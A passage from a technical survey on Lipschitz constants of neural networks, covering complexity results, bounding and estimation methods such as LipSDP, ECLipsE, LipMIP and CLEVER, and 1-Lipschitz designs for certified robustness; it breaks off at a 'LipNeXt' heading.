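The hard networks so far may have many inputs. With only a few inputs, listing a network's regions is more manageable, but the time required grows quickly with each added input. For a network with h hidden layers of n ReLUs and d inputs, it is proportional to n^(hd), apart from a polynomial factor. This is polynomial in n for fixed h and d, but with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs, n^(hd) is 10⁹ for three inputs and 10³⁰ for ten.

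An algorithm would be much faster if the number of inputs, d, affected only a multiplier in its running time, as in 2^d · N². Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable. Froese and colleagues proved that computing the exact constant of a network with one hidden layer is W[1]-hard in d, which is strong evidence that no such algorithm exists. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the exponent of N must grow in proportion to d, so listing the regions is already close to the best possible method.

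The hardness proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. The network has one input per colour, and the value of that input picks out a node. Groups of three ReLUs form narrow spikes at the values that represent nodes and at the sums of the values of two connected nodes. No two pairs of nodes have the same sum, so a sum identifies a single edge. There are T = k + k(k−1)/2 spike functions, one for each colour and one for each pair of colours. They can all be positive at once only if the chosen nodes are all connected. One extra input shifts the others together so that the slopes of the spikes add up. The constant is then at least 8T² if k such nodes exist and at most 8T² − 8 if they don't. For three colours, the network has only four inputs, and the task is to distinguish a constant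 of at least 288 from one of at most 280.

With unlimited depth, even a single input is enough to make the problem hard. Froese and colleagues build networks whose early layers read off the digits of one number and use them as if they were separate inputs. For such networks, approximation within any factor is NP-hard. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) gives a weaker result, ruling out factors below 22/21 on the interval from 0 to 1, and includes a function that shows where the difficulty comes from. On that interval,

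ReLU(2x) − 2 · ReLU(2x − 1)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding its output into another copy doubles the number of linear pieces, so 30 copies with 60 ReLUs in total have more than a billion pieces.

It does help to allow only nonnegative weights after the first layer, which makes the function convex. Froese and colleagues show that the ℓ1 constant of such a network can then be computed with only 2d linear programs, each solvable in polynomial time. The ℓ∞ constant takes 2^d of them. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, proved that computing the ℓ2 constant is still W[1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs, even with one hidden layer and all output weights equal to 1. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of Lp-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, did the same for the ℓp constant for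 every rational p strictly between 1 and infinity.

Approximation is easier for these one-hidden-layer convex networks. For any fixed accuracy, say 1%, there are algorithms in which d affects only the multiplier in the running time. However, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana showed that d also affects how quickly the running time grows as the allowed relative error ε shrinks. No deterministic algorithm can run in time equal to some function of d times a polynomial in N and 1/ε, under the standard assumption that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable.

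The table lists what each hardness result covers:

| Result | Hidden layers | Input norm | Number of inputs | What is hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaman and Virmaux | 1 | ℓ2 | Unlimited | Exact value |
| Jordan and Dimakis | 2 | ℓ1, ℓ∞ | Unlimited | Approximation within a nearly linear factor |
| Froese, Grillo and Skutella | 2 | Every ℓp | Unlimited | Approximation within any factor |
| Froese and colleagues | 1 | Every ℓp | Hard even as a small parameter | Exact value |
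| Froese and colleagues | 2 | Every ℓp | Hard even as a small parameter | Approximation within any factor |
| Froese and colleagues | Unlimited | Every ℓp | 1 | Approximation within any factor |
| Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana | 1, convex | ℓ2 | Hard even as a small parameter | Exact value, and approximation to high accuracy |

### What this means for a trained network

NP-hardness means that no efficient algorithm can compute the exact constant for every network unless P = NP, but the constant of a particular network may still be easy to compute. For example, the chain of ten identity blocks has a very loose product bound, but simplifying its formula shows that its constant is 1. Jordan and Dimakis point out that solvers for mixed-integer programs usually run much faster than their worst case. Their exact method, LipMIP, relies on this, though they do not expect it to scale to the largest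 image classifiers.

However, nobody has shown that training produces networks whose Lipschitz constants are easy to compute. Froese and colleagues note that each ReLU in their hard one-hidden-layer networks has only a few nonzero weights, all of moderate size, so assuming small or sparse weights may not make the problem easier. A useful assumption would have to keep the number of linear regions small, and they say it is unclear whether networks trained on real data satisfy such an assumption.

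The theorems also do not rule out good upper bounds. The product bound is always valid and takes little time to compute. No polynomial-time method can guarantee how close its bound will be on every network with two or more hidden layers, but the bound may still be close on networks trained to make it so, as in the experiment by Tsuzuku and colleagues.

Computing the radius directly is also hard. Brau and colleagues explain that complete verification, or determining whether any perturbation up to a given size can change a ReLU network's prediction, is NP-complete.

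### Attention has no global constant

For some networks, there is no finite constant to compute. Brau and colleagues note that feed-forward networks made of standard layers are all Lipschitz, except those with attention layers. Attention is the central component of transformers, the architecture of large language models and many image classifiers. An attention layer receives a list of vectors called tokens, which may represent patches of the image in an image classifier. It multiplies the tokens by learned matrices, then replaces each one with a weighted average of all of them. In the standard version, the weights are the softmax of dot products between tokens.

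The dot product's rate of change has no upper limit because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. The function x² has the same problem, since its slope, 2x, grows without limit as x increases. The softmax does not cause this problem, because its Lipschitz constant is ½.

A small case shows this. Let there be two tokens, each a single number, x₁ and x₂, and set all the learned weights to 1. The new value of the first token is an average of x₁ and x₂ with weights proportional to e^(x₁·x₁) and e^(x₁·x₂). At x₁ = 0 both weights are ½, so the output is x₂/2. A small increase in x₁ has two effects:

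- It raises the average directly, at a rate of ½.
- It moves weight onto the second token at a rate of x₂/4. Each unit of weight moved changes the output by x₂, so this adds x₂²/4.

The slope is therefore ½ + x₂²/4, which is 25.5 when x₂ is 10 and about 2,500 when x₂ is 100. The slope exceeds any value of L when x₂ is large enough, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists. A product bound that includes such a layer is infinite.

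Restricting the inputs solves this problem. If both tokens lie between −R and R, the slope of the output with respect to x₁ is at most 1 + 1.5R². More generally, attention is a smooth function, so its slope has a finite maximum on any closed and bounded region. Pixel values between 0 and 1 form such a region, and the layers before the attention layer map it to another bounded region. The network therefore has a finite local constant over the valid images. This constant is enough to certify perturbations that produce other valid images.

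The resulting bound may still be too large to be useful. In the example, it grows with the square of the tokens' range. Attention outputs an average, so it doesn't widen that range here, but the linear layers between attention layers can. The bounds for successive attention layers may then grow with depth, and the product bound multiplies them.

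## Methods that bound or estimate the constant

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so most methods return either a proven upper bound or an estimate that may be too high or too low. A few return the exact value, but only for small networks.

An estimate of the Lipschitz constant cannot certify robustness, because it may be too low, which would make the radius too large. Suppose the predicted class's score exceeds the next highest by 1, and the true Lipschitz constant of this margin is 10. The decision boundary may be only 0.1 away, but an estimate of 5 would give a radius of 0.2. Proven upper bounds and exact values avoid this error because they are never below the true constant.

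A small function is useful for comparing the methods:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

The ramp function, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), is 0 up to x = 0, rises linearly to 1 at x = 1 and stays there, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. As a network, it has a first layer that feeds x to two neurons and a second layer that combines their outputs with weights 1 and −1. Both layers have spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2.

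### Power iteration for layer norms

The product bound requires the spectral norm of every weight matrix. Exact algorithms take time proportional to m³ for an m × m matrix, so software usually approximates the norm by power iteration. This method starts with a random vector v, multiplies it by the matrix W and then by its transpose Wᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns v closer to the direction that W stretches most, and the length of Wv is the current estimate of the norm. Luo and colleagues give the error after T rounds as proportional to (σ₂/σ₁)^T, where σ₁ is the largest singular value and σ₂ the second largest, so convergence is slow when the two are nearly equal.

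The matrix of a convolutional layer is usually too large to write out. Scaman and Virmaux avoid writing it out by using the fact that, for any linear layer f(x) = Mx + b, the gradient of ½‖f(x) − f(0)‖² is MᵀMx. Standard deep-learning software can compute that gradient, so it can run power iteration on a convolution without forming M.

Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, because W stretches no vector by more than that norm. For a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 3 and 2, and a starting vector with equal components, the estimates are 2.55 at the start, 2.86 after one round and 2.97 after two, while the true norm is 3. A product of such estimates is therefore slightly too small to be a proven upper bound, although the error is negligible after enough rounds.

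The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, bounds the spectral norm from above but can be much larger. For the ten-layer network with two inputs that Scaman and Virmaux trained, the product of Frobenius norms was 7.3 million, while the product of spectral norms was 19,248. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, mention Gram iteration as a more advanced method for convolutions. It replaces W by WᵀW, which squares the singular values, and takes the square root of the new matrix's Frobenius norm. Repeating this tightens the bound, which for the 2 × 2 example falls from 3.61 to 3.14 and then to 3.01.

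### AutoLip and SeqLip

AutoLip, by Scaman and Virmaux, extends the product bound to networks that are not simple chains. It goes through the network's operations in order and bounds how fast each result can change with the network's input. If an operation has several inputs, AutoLip multiplies each input's bound by the operation's greatest sensitivity to that input, then adds the products. For a block that computes x + g(x), as in residual networks, the bound is 1 plus the bound for g. For a chain of layers with 1-Lipschitz activations, AutoLip gives the product bound.

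SeqLip tightens this bound for chains by taking into account that consecutive layers may stretch different directions. At any input, the network's Jacobian is a product of weight matrices with a diagonal matrix between each pair, whose entries are the slopes of the activations. For ReLU, each slope is 0 or 1. SeqLip proceeds as follows:

1. It ignores which combinations of slopes can really occur and allows all of them.
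2. It splits every inner weight matrix into two factors using its singular value decomposition, and gives each factor the square roots of the singular values.
3. For each activation layer, it finds the slopes that maximise the norm of the product of the two factors around that layer.
4. It multiplies these maxima.

For the earlier example of two layers that triple different coordinates, SeqLip gives 3 instead of the product bound of 9, because no choice of slopes can align the two directions. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), also discussed earlier, it gives 2, the same as the product bound, because it allows both ReLUs to be on at once.

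Trying every combination of slopes is feasible for layers of up to about 20 neurons, which have about a million combinations. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux use a variant called Greedy SeqLip, which searches by gradient ascent. Its result was within 1% of the true maximum wherever they could check. But the search can miss the maximum and return a number that is too small, so Greedy SeqLip does not give a proven bound. For very large layers, they also keep only the 200 largest singular values, which can lower the result further.

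They compared the methods on convolutional networks trained on MNIST. The last column gives the steepest gradient that they found by simulated annealing, a random search that gradually becomes more selective:

| Layers | Product bound | Greedy SeqLip | Steepest gradient found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 790 | 335 | 22.2 |
| 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 |
| 10 | 4.5 million | 820,000 | 107.8 |

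For ten layers, SeqLip is about five times lower than the product bound but still 7,600 times higher than the steepest gradient found. Some of this gap is probably because the search missed steeper gradients. On the ten-layer network with two inputs, annealing found a slope of 5.77, while checking the gradients at the data points found 10.04 and a fine grid found 17.1. For AlexNet, Greedy SeqLip lowered the bound from 36 million to 5.45 million, which is still far too large to certify a useful radius.

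### LipSDP

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, developed LipSDP, which bounds the whole network at once. It relies on a property called slope restriction: a line through any two points on the graph of the activation function has a slope between two fixed numbers. For ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, these numbers are 0 and 1. So if a neuron's input changes by u, its output changes by some v between 0 and u. This is equivalent to the inequality

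v(u − v) ≥ 0.

LipSDP combines these inequalities into a proof of a Lipschitz bound. Let Δx be the change in the network's input and Δf the change in its output. For a candidate bound L, LipSDP looks for a nonnegative weight λ for each neuron such that

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² − the sum of 2λv(u − v) over all neurons ≥ 0

for every Δx and every possible list of changes v. In a real network, every term in the sum is nonnegative. So L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² must be nonnegative too, which makes L a Lipschitz bound.

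For the ramp, both neurons' inputs change by Δx. With L = 1 and both weights equal to 1, the left side simplifies to (Δx − v₁ − v₂)², which is never negative. LipSDP therefore proves a bound of 1, which is the exact constant and half the product bound.

For larger networks, a computer has to find the weights λ. The left side is a quadratic function of the unknown changes, so it is never negative exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalue. For a network with one hidden layer and weight matrices W₁ and W₂, this matrix has diagonal blocks L²I and 2Λ − W₂ᵀW₂ and off-diagonal blocks −ΛW₁ and its transpose, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the weights λ. The entries depend linearly on L² and λ, so minimising L² under this condition is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem for which solvers can find the global minimum.

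The LipSDP semidefinite program is slow to solve because its matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron. Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds for a hidden layer of 500 neurons and 12 minutes for one of 3,000. Six times as many neurons took about 140 times as long, so the time grew almost with the cube of the width. A faster version, LipSDP-Layer, uses one weight per layer and took 8 minutes for the larger network. For deeper networks, they split the layers into groups and multiplied the groups' bounds, which let them bound a network of 500 hidden layers with 100 neurons each in about 12 minutes. Multiplying the bounds brings back some of the looseness of the product bound.

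On networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, LipSDP gave tighter bounds than SeqLip. Fazlyab and colleagues conclude that their bounds almost equal the true constants, because they are close to a "naive lower bound", the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices. This does not follow for ReLU networks, because the product ignores the activations and its norm can exceed the true constant. For example, the norm is 2 for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), although the constant is 1.

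An activation that returns its input unchanged satisfies the slope restriction, so every LipSDP bound must be at least as large as the norm of the product of the network's weight matrices. If a bound is close to this norm, no other method could do much better using the slope restriction alone. The true constant could still be much smaller. For example, LipSDP returns 2 for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x and so has a constant of 1.

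### The error in LipSDP's coupled version

The 2019 paper also proposed LipSDP-Network, which adds a weight for every pair of neurons, and described it as the most accurate version. Its extra constraints assume that the slope restriction also applies to differences between neurons, so that if the input changes of two neurons differ by a, their output changes differ by between 0 and a.

The ramp shows that this is false. When x goes from 0 to 1, the first neuron's input rises from 0 to 1 and the second's rises from −1 to 0, so their input changes differ by 0. But the first neuron's output rises from 0 to 1 while the second's stays at 0, so their output changes differ by 1. The assumption holds if both neurons start from the same input value.

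The false constraint can produce a false bound. For the ramp, it implies that the two outputs always change by the same amount, and therefore that f never changes. LipSDP-Network then accepts every positive L as a bound for a function whose Lipschitz constant is 1. A radius computed from such a bound would not guarantee robustness.

ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, refer to counterexamples that Pauli and colleagues had reported. They note that a diagonal matrix of weights, with one weight per neuron and none for pairs, avoids the problem. LipSDP-Neuron, the version described above, has this form, and so does LipSDP-Layer. Both remain valid, and Syed and Hu also use the diagonal form.

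### Solving LipSDP one layer at a time

Newer methods avoid the large matrix by working through the network one layer at a time. *ECLipsE* (2024), by Xu and Sivaranjani, introduced two of them. Both pass a matrix M from layer to layer that limits how the layer's outputs can change. If w is the change in those outputs, then

wᵀMw ≤ ‖Δx‖².

The possible changes lie inside an ellipsoid. The product bound passes on only the radius of a sphere, so it loses the information about direction.

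At the network's input, M is the identity matrix. For a layer with weights W, the method chooses a diagonal matrix Λ of positive neuron weights and computes the next matrix as

2Λ − ΛWM⁻¹WᵀΛ.

This follows from the slope restriction, as LipSDP does, and is valid for any Λ that keeps the new matrix positive definite. At the last layer, the Lipschitz bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WM⁻¹Wᵀ.

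ECLipsE finds each Λ with a small semidefinite program. ECLipsE-Fast uses a formula that gives every neuron in the layer the weight 1/s, where s is the largest eigenvalue of WM⁻¹Wᵀ. It needs no solver, only about one norm calculation per layer. Syed and Hu report that ECLipsE-Fast's bounds are consistently tighter than the product bound but looser than those from semidefinite programs. For the ramp, ECLipsE-Fast gives a bound of √2 (about 1.41), compared with 2 from the product bound and 1 from LipSDP.

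Syed and Hu found that the formula's weights are not always the best ones. They multiply these weights by a number c between 0 and 2, where c = 1 gives ECLipsE-Fast. On the ramp the bound becomes √(2/c), which is 1.03 for c = 1.9. ECLipsE-Fast computes its weights without using the next layer, even though that layer's weight matrix determines which directions of the ellipsoid matter. Syed and Hu derive several other formulas for Λ, some based on row sums, which are faster to compute than eigenvalues. No theory predicts which formula will be best for a given network, but all of them give proven bounds, so one can compute several and keep the smallest.

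These gains require passing M forward. If LipSDP is split into separate programs for each layer, ul Abdeen and colleagues prove that the best value for each is the layer's squared spectral norm, which gives the product bound again. For training, they check the layer conditions only on random low-dimensional subspaces and report experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A matrix condition can hold on a subspace and fail elsewhere, so a certificate would still require checking the full condition.

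Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, extended the layer-by-layer approach to regions around an input. Within a small region, many neurons have a narrower range of slopes than 0 to 1. Near x = 1, for instance, the two ReLUs in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) have slopes of 1 and 0, which gives a bound of 1, whereas global LipSDP gives 2. The method uses its bounds for earlier layers to narrow the slope ranges in the next one. In their experiments, it ran several orders of magnitude faster than traditional semidefinite methods. For very small regions, its bounds approached the norm of the Jacobian at the centre, which no valid bound can fall below. A closed-form version gives tighter bounds than ECLipsE-Fast.

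All these methods help mainly with deep networks, because their running time grows linearly with the number of layers. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth. The original LipSDP takes polynomial time, as Syed and Hu point out, so Xu and Sivaranjani overstate the difference when they describe its running time as exponential in depth.

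Wide layers remain a problem, especially convolutional ones. *ECLipsE* handles a convolutional layer only by unrolling it into an ordinary matrix. A layer that produces 64 channels from a 32 × 32 image has 65,536 outputs, so a full matrix M for it has 4.3 billion entries and needs about 17 gigabytes in single precision. Syed and Hu still describe the product bound as arguably the most popular choice for large networks.

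### Local bounds from activation ranges

Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues published in 2018, bounds a ReLU network's local Lipschitz constant without solving an optimisation problem. It computes lower and upper limits on each neuron's input, layer by layer, for a region around a given network input. These limits determine which neurons are always on in that region, which are always off, and which may be either.

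With one hidden layer, each entry of the gradient is a sum of contributions from the neurons that are on. Fast-Lip adds up the contributions of the neurons that are always on, then adds only the positive contributions of the undecided neurons to get an upper limit, and only the negative ones to get a lower limit. Suppose the neurons that are always on contribute 1 in total and three undecided neurons could contribute 2, 0.5 and −3. The entry is then at most 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5 and at least 1 − 3 = −2, so its absolute value is at most 3.5. The dual norm of the vector of these absolute-value limits bounds the local constant. For deeper networks, Fast-Lip repeats this layer by layer.

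On the ramp, this gives the exact local constant in any region where each of the two neurons stays on or stays off throughout. Between x = 1.2 and x = 2, for example, both neurons are on and their slopes cancel, so the bound is 0, while global methods cannot give a bound below 1.

The bounds become looser in larger regions and deeper networks because more neurons are undecided and because the limits on their inputs treat earlier neurons as if they could vary independently. For example, if two neurons both output x, and x lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic gives it a range from −1 to 1. Branch-and-bound methods such as LipBaB tighten the bounds by splitting the region into smaller parts and bounding the constant in each one.

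### LipMIP's exact search

LipMIP computes the exact local constant by writing the network and its gradient as a mixed-integer program. Jordan and Dimakis give each ReLU a variable that is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. One set of linear constraints makes these variables consistent with the input as it passes forward through the network. Another set computes the gradient backward, multiplying by the ReLU's variable at each step. The program then maximises the gradient's dual norm over the input region.

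Multiplication is not linear, but a product y = z·a, where a is 0 or 1 and z lies between known limits l and h, can be written as four linear inequalities:

- y is at least l·a and at most h·a, so y is 0 when a is 0;
- y is at least z − h(1 − a) and at most z − l(1 − a), so y equals z when a is 1.

This is why LipMIP needs a bounded region, and it gets the limits from the same kind of calculation as Fast-Lip.

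Most solvers maintain a valid upper bound while they search, so one can stop a slow search early and still have a certificate. A faster version called LipLP lets the on/off variables take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program whose answer is a proven upper bound. The exact method covers the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms and applies to networks with a single output. To certify a prediction, one can use the difference between two class scores as that output.

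Exact values are also useful for studying training, because an upper bound can change even when the network's true constant does not. Jordan and Dimakis found that the true constant rose as they trained a small network on synthetic data. Penalising the squared weights gave a larger constant than no penalty, and adversarial training kept the constant lowest.

### CLEVER and gradient masking

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues also published in 2018, estimates the local constant by sampling. It draws random points in a ball around the input and, at each point, computes the gradient of the difference between two class scores. The largest sampled gradient norm may fall below the true constant but cannot exceed it, so CLEVER extrapolates from the sample to try to correct the underestimate.

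The extrapolation uses extreme-value theory, which describes how the maximum of a large random sample behaves. If the distribution of suitably rescaled maxima converges as the sample grows, the limit must belong to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end. CLEVER fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima from many batches of points and uses its upper end as an estimate of the Lipschitz constant. Dividing the margin by this estimate gives the CLEVER score, which estimates the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation.

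The method works on large networks because it needs only gradients. But, as Luo and colleagues note, it provides no formal certificate. A million samples have about a 0.1% chance of including a point from a steep region that fills a billionth of the ball. The gradients at the other points may give no sign of that region, because in ReLU networks the gradient jumps from one linear region to the next.

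Ian Goodfellow argued in 2018 that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate robustness. Gradient masking means that a network's gradients are small or uninformative at most points even though adversarial examples exist nearby. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the image enters the network. The output then changes only when a pixel crosses a rounding threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER therefore estimates a Lipschitz constant of zero and gives an infinite score, but an attacker can still change the prediction by pushing pixels over the thresholds.

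Rounding is not Lipschitz, so CLEVER's theory does not cover this example. Replacing each jump with a steep ramp makes the function Lipschitz, but if the ramps are narrow enough, random samples will almost always miss them. Masked gradients can therefore mislead CLEVER as they mislead gradient-based attacks, and a high score may reflect masking rather than robustness, as happened with many of the ICLR 2018 defences. Proven upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant do not have this weakness because they cover the ramps.

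### The methods on the same network

Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP's exact values to measure the errors of the other methods. One test used networks with 60 hidden neurons that tell the digit 1 from the digit 7 in MNIST, within ℓ∞ distance 0.1 of an input. The other used networks with 70 hidden neurons and ten inputs, trained on synthetic data, over the whole range from 0 to 1 for every input. The table gives each result as a multiple of the exact constant, with the average running time:

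| Method | Type of result | MNIST | Time | Synthetic data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | Upper bound | 3.13 | under 0.001 s | 10.97 | under 0.001 s |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | 2.14 | 21 s | 1.39 | 2.7 s |
| Fast-Lip | Upper bound | 1.63 | 0.002 s | 4.88 | 0.001 s |
| LipLP | Upper bound | 1.39 | 0.2 s | 4.62 | 0.03 s |
| LipMIP | Exact | 1 | 69 s | 1 | 39 s |
| SeqLip | Estimate | 2.20 | 0.02 s | 1.99 | 0.02 s |
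| CLEVER | Estimate | 0.63 | 21 s | 1.28 | 1.8 s |
| Largest sampled gradient | Lower bound | 0.58 | 0.3 s | 0.67 | 0.3 s |

The best upper bound depends on the region. Fast-Lip and LipLP gave tighter bounds than LipSDP in the small region around an MNIST image, where they could determine the state of more neurons. LipSDP was much tighter over the whole range of the synthetic inputs. The MNIST test also puts LipSDP at a disadvantage, because LipSDP bounds the global ℓ2 constant and the test compares bounds on a local ℓ∞ constant. Converting an ℓ2 bound to ℓ∞ can multiply it by as much as the square root of the number of inputs, which is 28 for MNIST.

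CLEVER underestimated the constant on MNIST and overestimated it on the synthetic data, so no fixed correction would make its estimates safe. With the MNIST estimate, the margin formula would give a radius about 1.6 times as large as the exact constant allows.

These networks are tiny, yet LipMIP took more than a minute on average for 60 neurons, and its running time varied widely between cases. Jordan and Dimakis also found that the absolute errors of the other methods grew during training. A method's accuracy on small or untrained networks may therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy on large trained ones, where nobody can compute the exact constant for comparison.

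## Networks built to have a known constant

Tight Lipschitz bounds take too long to compute for an ordinary trained network, and the bounds that are quick to compute are loose. The alternative is to build the network so that its bound is known before training. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the product bound is at most 1, whatever weights the training produces. Brau and colleagues describe this as by far the most common design for networks with a controlled constant. In the ℓ2 norm, the certified radius of a 1-Lipschitz network is its margin divided by √2, so computing it takes one forward pass.

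Since ReLU already meets this condition, the work lies in keeping the spectral norm of every weight matrix at or below 1.

### Orthogonal weights and activations that preserve length

A bound of 1 can be valid but very loose. For example, a layer that leaves the first coordinate unchanged and divides the second by 3 has a spectral norm of 1, but ten such layers divide the second coordinate by 59,049. If two classes differ only in that coordinate, the certified radius is too small by at least that factor. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that a stack of 1-Lipschitz layers can shrink differences too much in this way.

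The product bound for a chain of orthogonal layers is exact in every direction. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, which means that all its singular values are 1. Such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, and so does any product of orthogonal matrices.

ReLU between the layers can still shorten a vector, because it replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The two layers in this formula each have spectral norm √2, so scaling them down to norm 1 gives |x|/2. Its slope is only ½, so certificates based on it cover half the true distance. Brau and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Anil and colleagues that a plain chain of norm-limited ReLU layers cannot represent |x| while preserving the gradient's length.

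Designers of 1-Lipschitz networks often replace ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's outputs into small groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so it preserves the length of the gradient. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MinMax. ReLU also works in a layer that adds its input back, because x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x|, whose slope is 1 or −1. The CPL and SLL layer designs extend this formula to matrices.

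### A penalty for weights that are not orthogonal

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the Frobenius norm and β sets the strength. The penalty is zero only if W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues show that, with the right step size, one gradient step on this penalty turns each singular value σ into 1.5σ − 0.5σ³. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

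In real training, the classification loss pulls the weights away from orthogonality, and there is only time for a few penalty steps after each update. The weights end up close to orthogonal, which does not guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1. If each of 32 layers has a spectral norm of 1.05, the product bound is 1.05³², or about 4.8. Dividing the margin by √2 alone would then give a radius 4.8 times as large as the bound supports. A valid certificate requires computing an upper bound on each layer's norm after training and dividing the margin by √2 times the product of these bounds. The penalty is useful because it keeps that product small.

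### A map from free parameters to valid weights

In the second approach, the weights can never leave the valid set. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and the layer uses W = Φ(θ), where the map Φ always returns a matrix with a spectral norm of at most 1. Ordinary gradient descent on θ then works without changes.

Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues proposed in 2018, divides θ by its spectral norm. It has two weaknesses:

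- It guarantees only that the largest singular value is 1. A diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 becomes one with entries 1 and ⅓, which is the shrinking layer described above.
- Power iteration, the usual way to compute the norm, underestimates it. Dividing by 2.86 when the norm is 3 leaves a matrix with norm 1.05.

The Cayley transform produces a matrix that is orthogonal:

1. Compute A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A.
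2. Set W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The inverse always exists. For a skew-symmetric matrix, x · Ax = 0 for every x, so x · (I + A)x = ‖x‖², and (I + A)x can be zero only if x is zero. To check that W is orthogonal, transpose it, which gives Wᵀ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). Then

WᵀW = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The two middle factors commute, because their product is I − A² in either order. Swapping them reduces the whole expression to I. For a 2 × 2 example, let A have 0.5 in the upper right corner, −0.5 in the lower left and zeros on the diagonal. The construction gives the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), a rotation by about 53 degrees.

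Trockman and Kolter extended this to convolutions in 2021. If a convolution wraps around at the edges of the image, the Fourier transform turns it into a separate small matrix for each frequency, and the Cayley transform can make each of these orthogonal. Training requires a matrix inverse for every frequency, and Fourier transforms are still needed when the finished network is used.

Other maps require less computation. AOL (almost-orthogonal layers) divides each column of θ by a number computed from the entries of θᵀθ, which limits the norm to 1 without any inverse. The result does not have to be orthogonal, but *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that in experiments AOL layers come close to orthogonality by the end of training.

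### Training on the set of orthogonal matrices

The third approach uses neither a penalty nor a map. It starts with orthogonal weights and changes the optimiser so that every update keeps them orthogonal. An update has two steps:

1. Remove the part of the gradient that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices.
2. Follow the curved set in the remaining direction, by multiplying W by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix. That exponential is always orthogonal, and so is its product with W.

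The second step is necessary because a straight step leaves the set. Starting from the 2 × 2 identity matrix, a straight step of 0.1 tangent to the set gives the matrix with rows (1, −0.1) and (0.1, 1). This matrix stretches every vector by 0.5%, and a thousand such steps would stretch it by a factor of about 145. The exponential gives a rotation by 0.1 radians, which keeps every vector's length the same.

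Matrix exponentials take a lot of computation, but Hu and colleagues note that large models need small learning rates, which keep the matrix A in the exponent small. They therefore use only the first few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + …, which adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. Their shortest version, used when the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, stretches vectors by at most about two parts in ten million per step. To stop these errors from accumulating, they replace each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

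This approach works for matrices, but Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent that acts directly on convolution filters, so LipNeXt does not use convolutions.

### A loss that enlarges the margin

A Lipschitz constant of 1 makes a network's certificates valid, but they are large only where the margin is also large. A large margin alone is not enough. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image at which an ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, yet the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of 0.24 at the same image.

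A 1-Lipschitz network cannot scale up its scores freely, because its margin is at most √2 times the distance to the boundary. The loss should therefore reward a lead that is large enough to certify the radius one wants. For a target radius ε, the hinge loss does this directly:

max(0, √2·ε − lead),

where the lead is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. For ε = 0.5 the required lead is 0.71. An image with a lead of 0.2 has a loss of 0.51, and an image with a lead of 1 has a loss of zero, so training can concentrate on the images that still lack a certificate.

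Prach and Lampert use a smooth version. They subtract an offset m, typically √2·ε, from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy, and they divide the scores by a temperature t. With two classes, the loss is

t · log(1 + e^((m − lead)/t)).

As t approaches zero, this loss becomes the hinge loss. With a larger t, the loss keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows well beyond m, which raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy. LipNeXt trains with a related loss, EMMA, which adjusts the offset according to the class closest to overtaking the correct one.

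### LipNeXt

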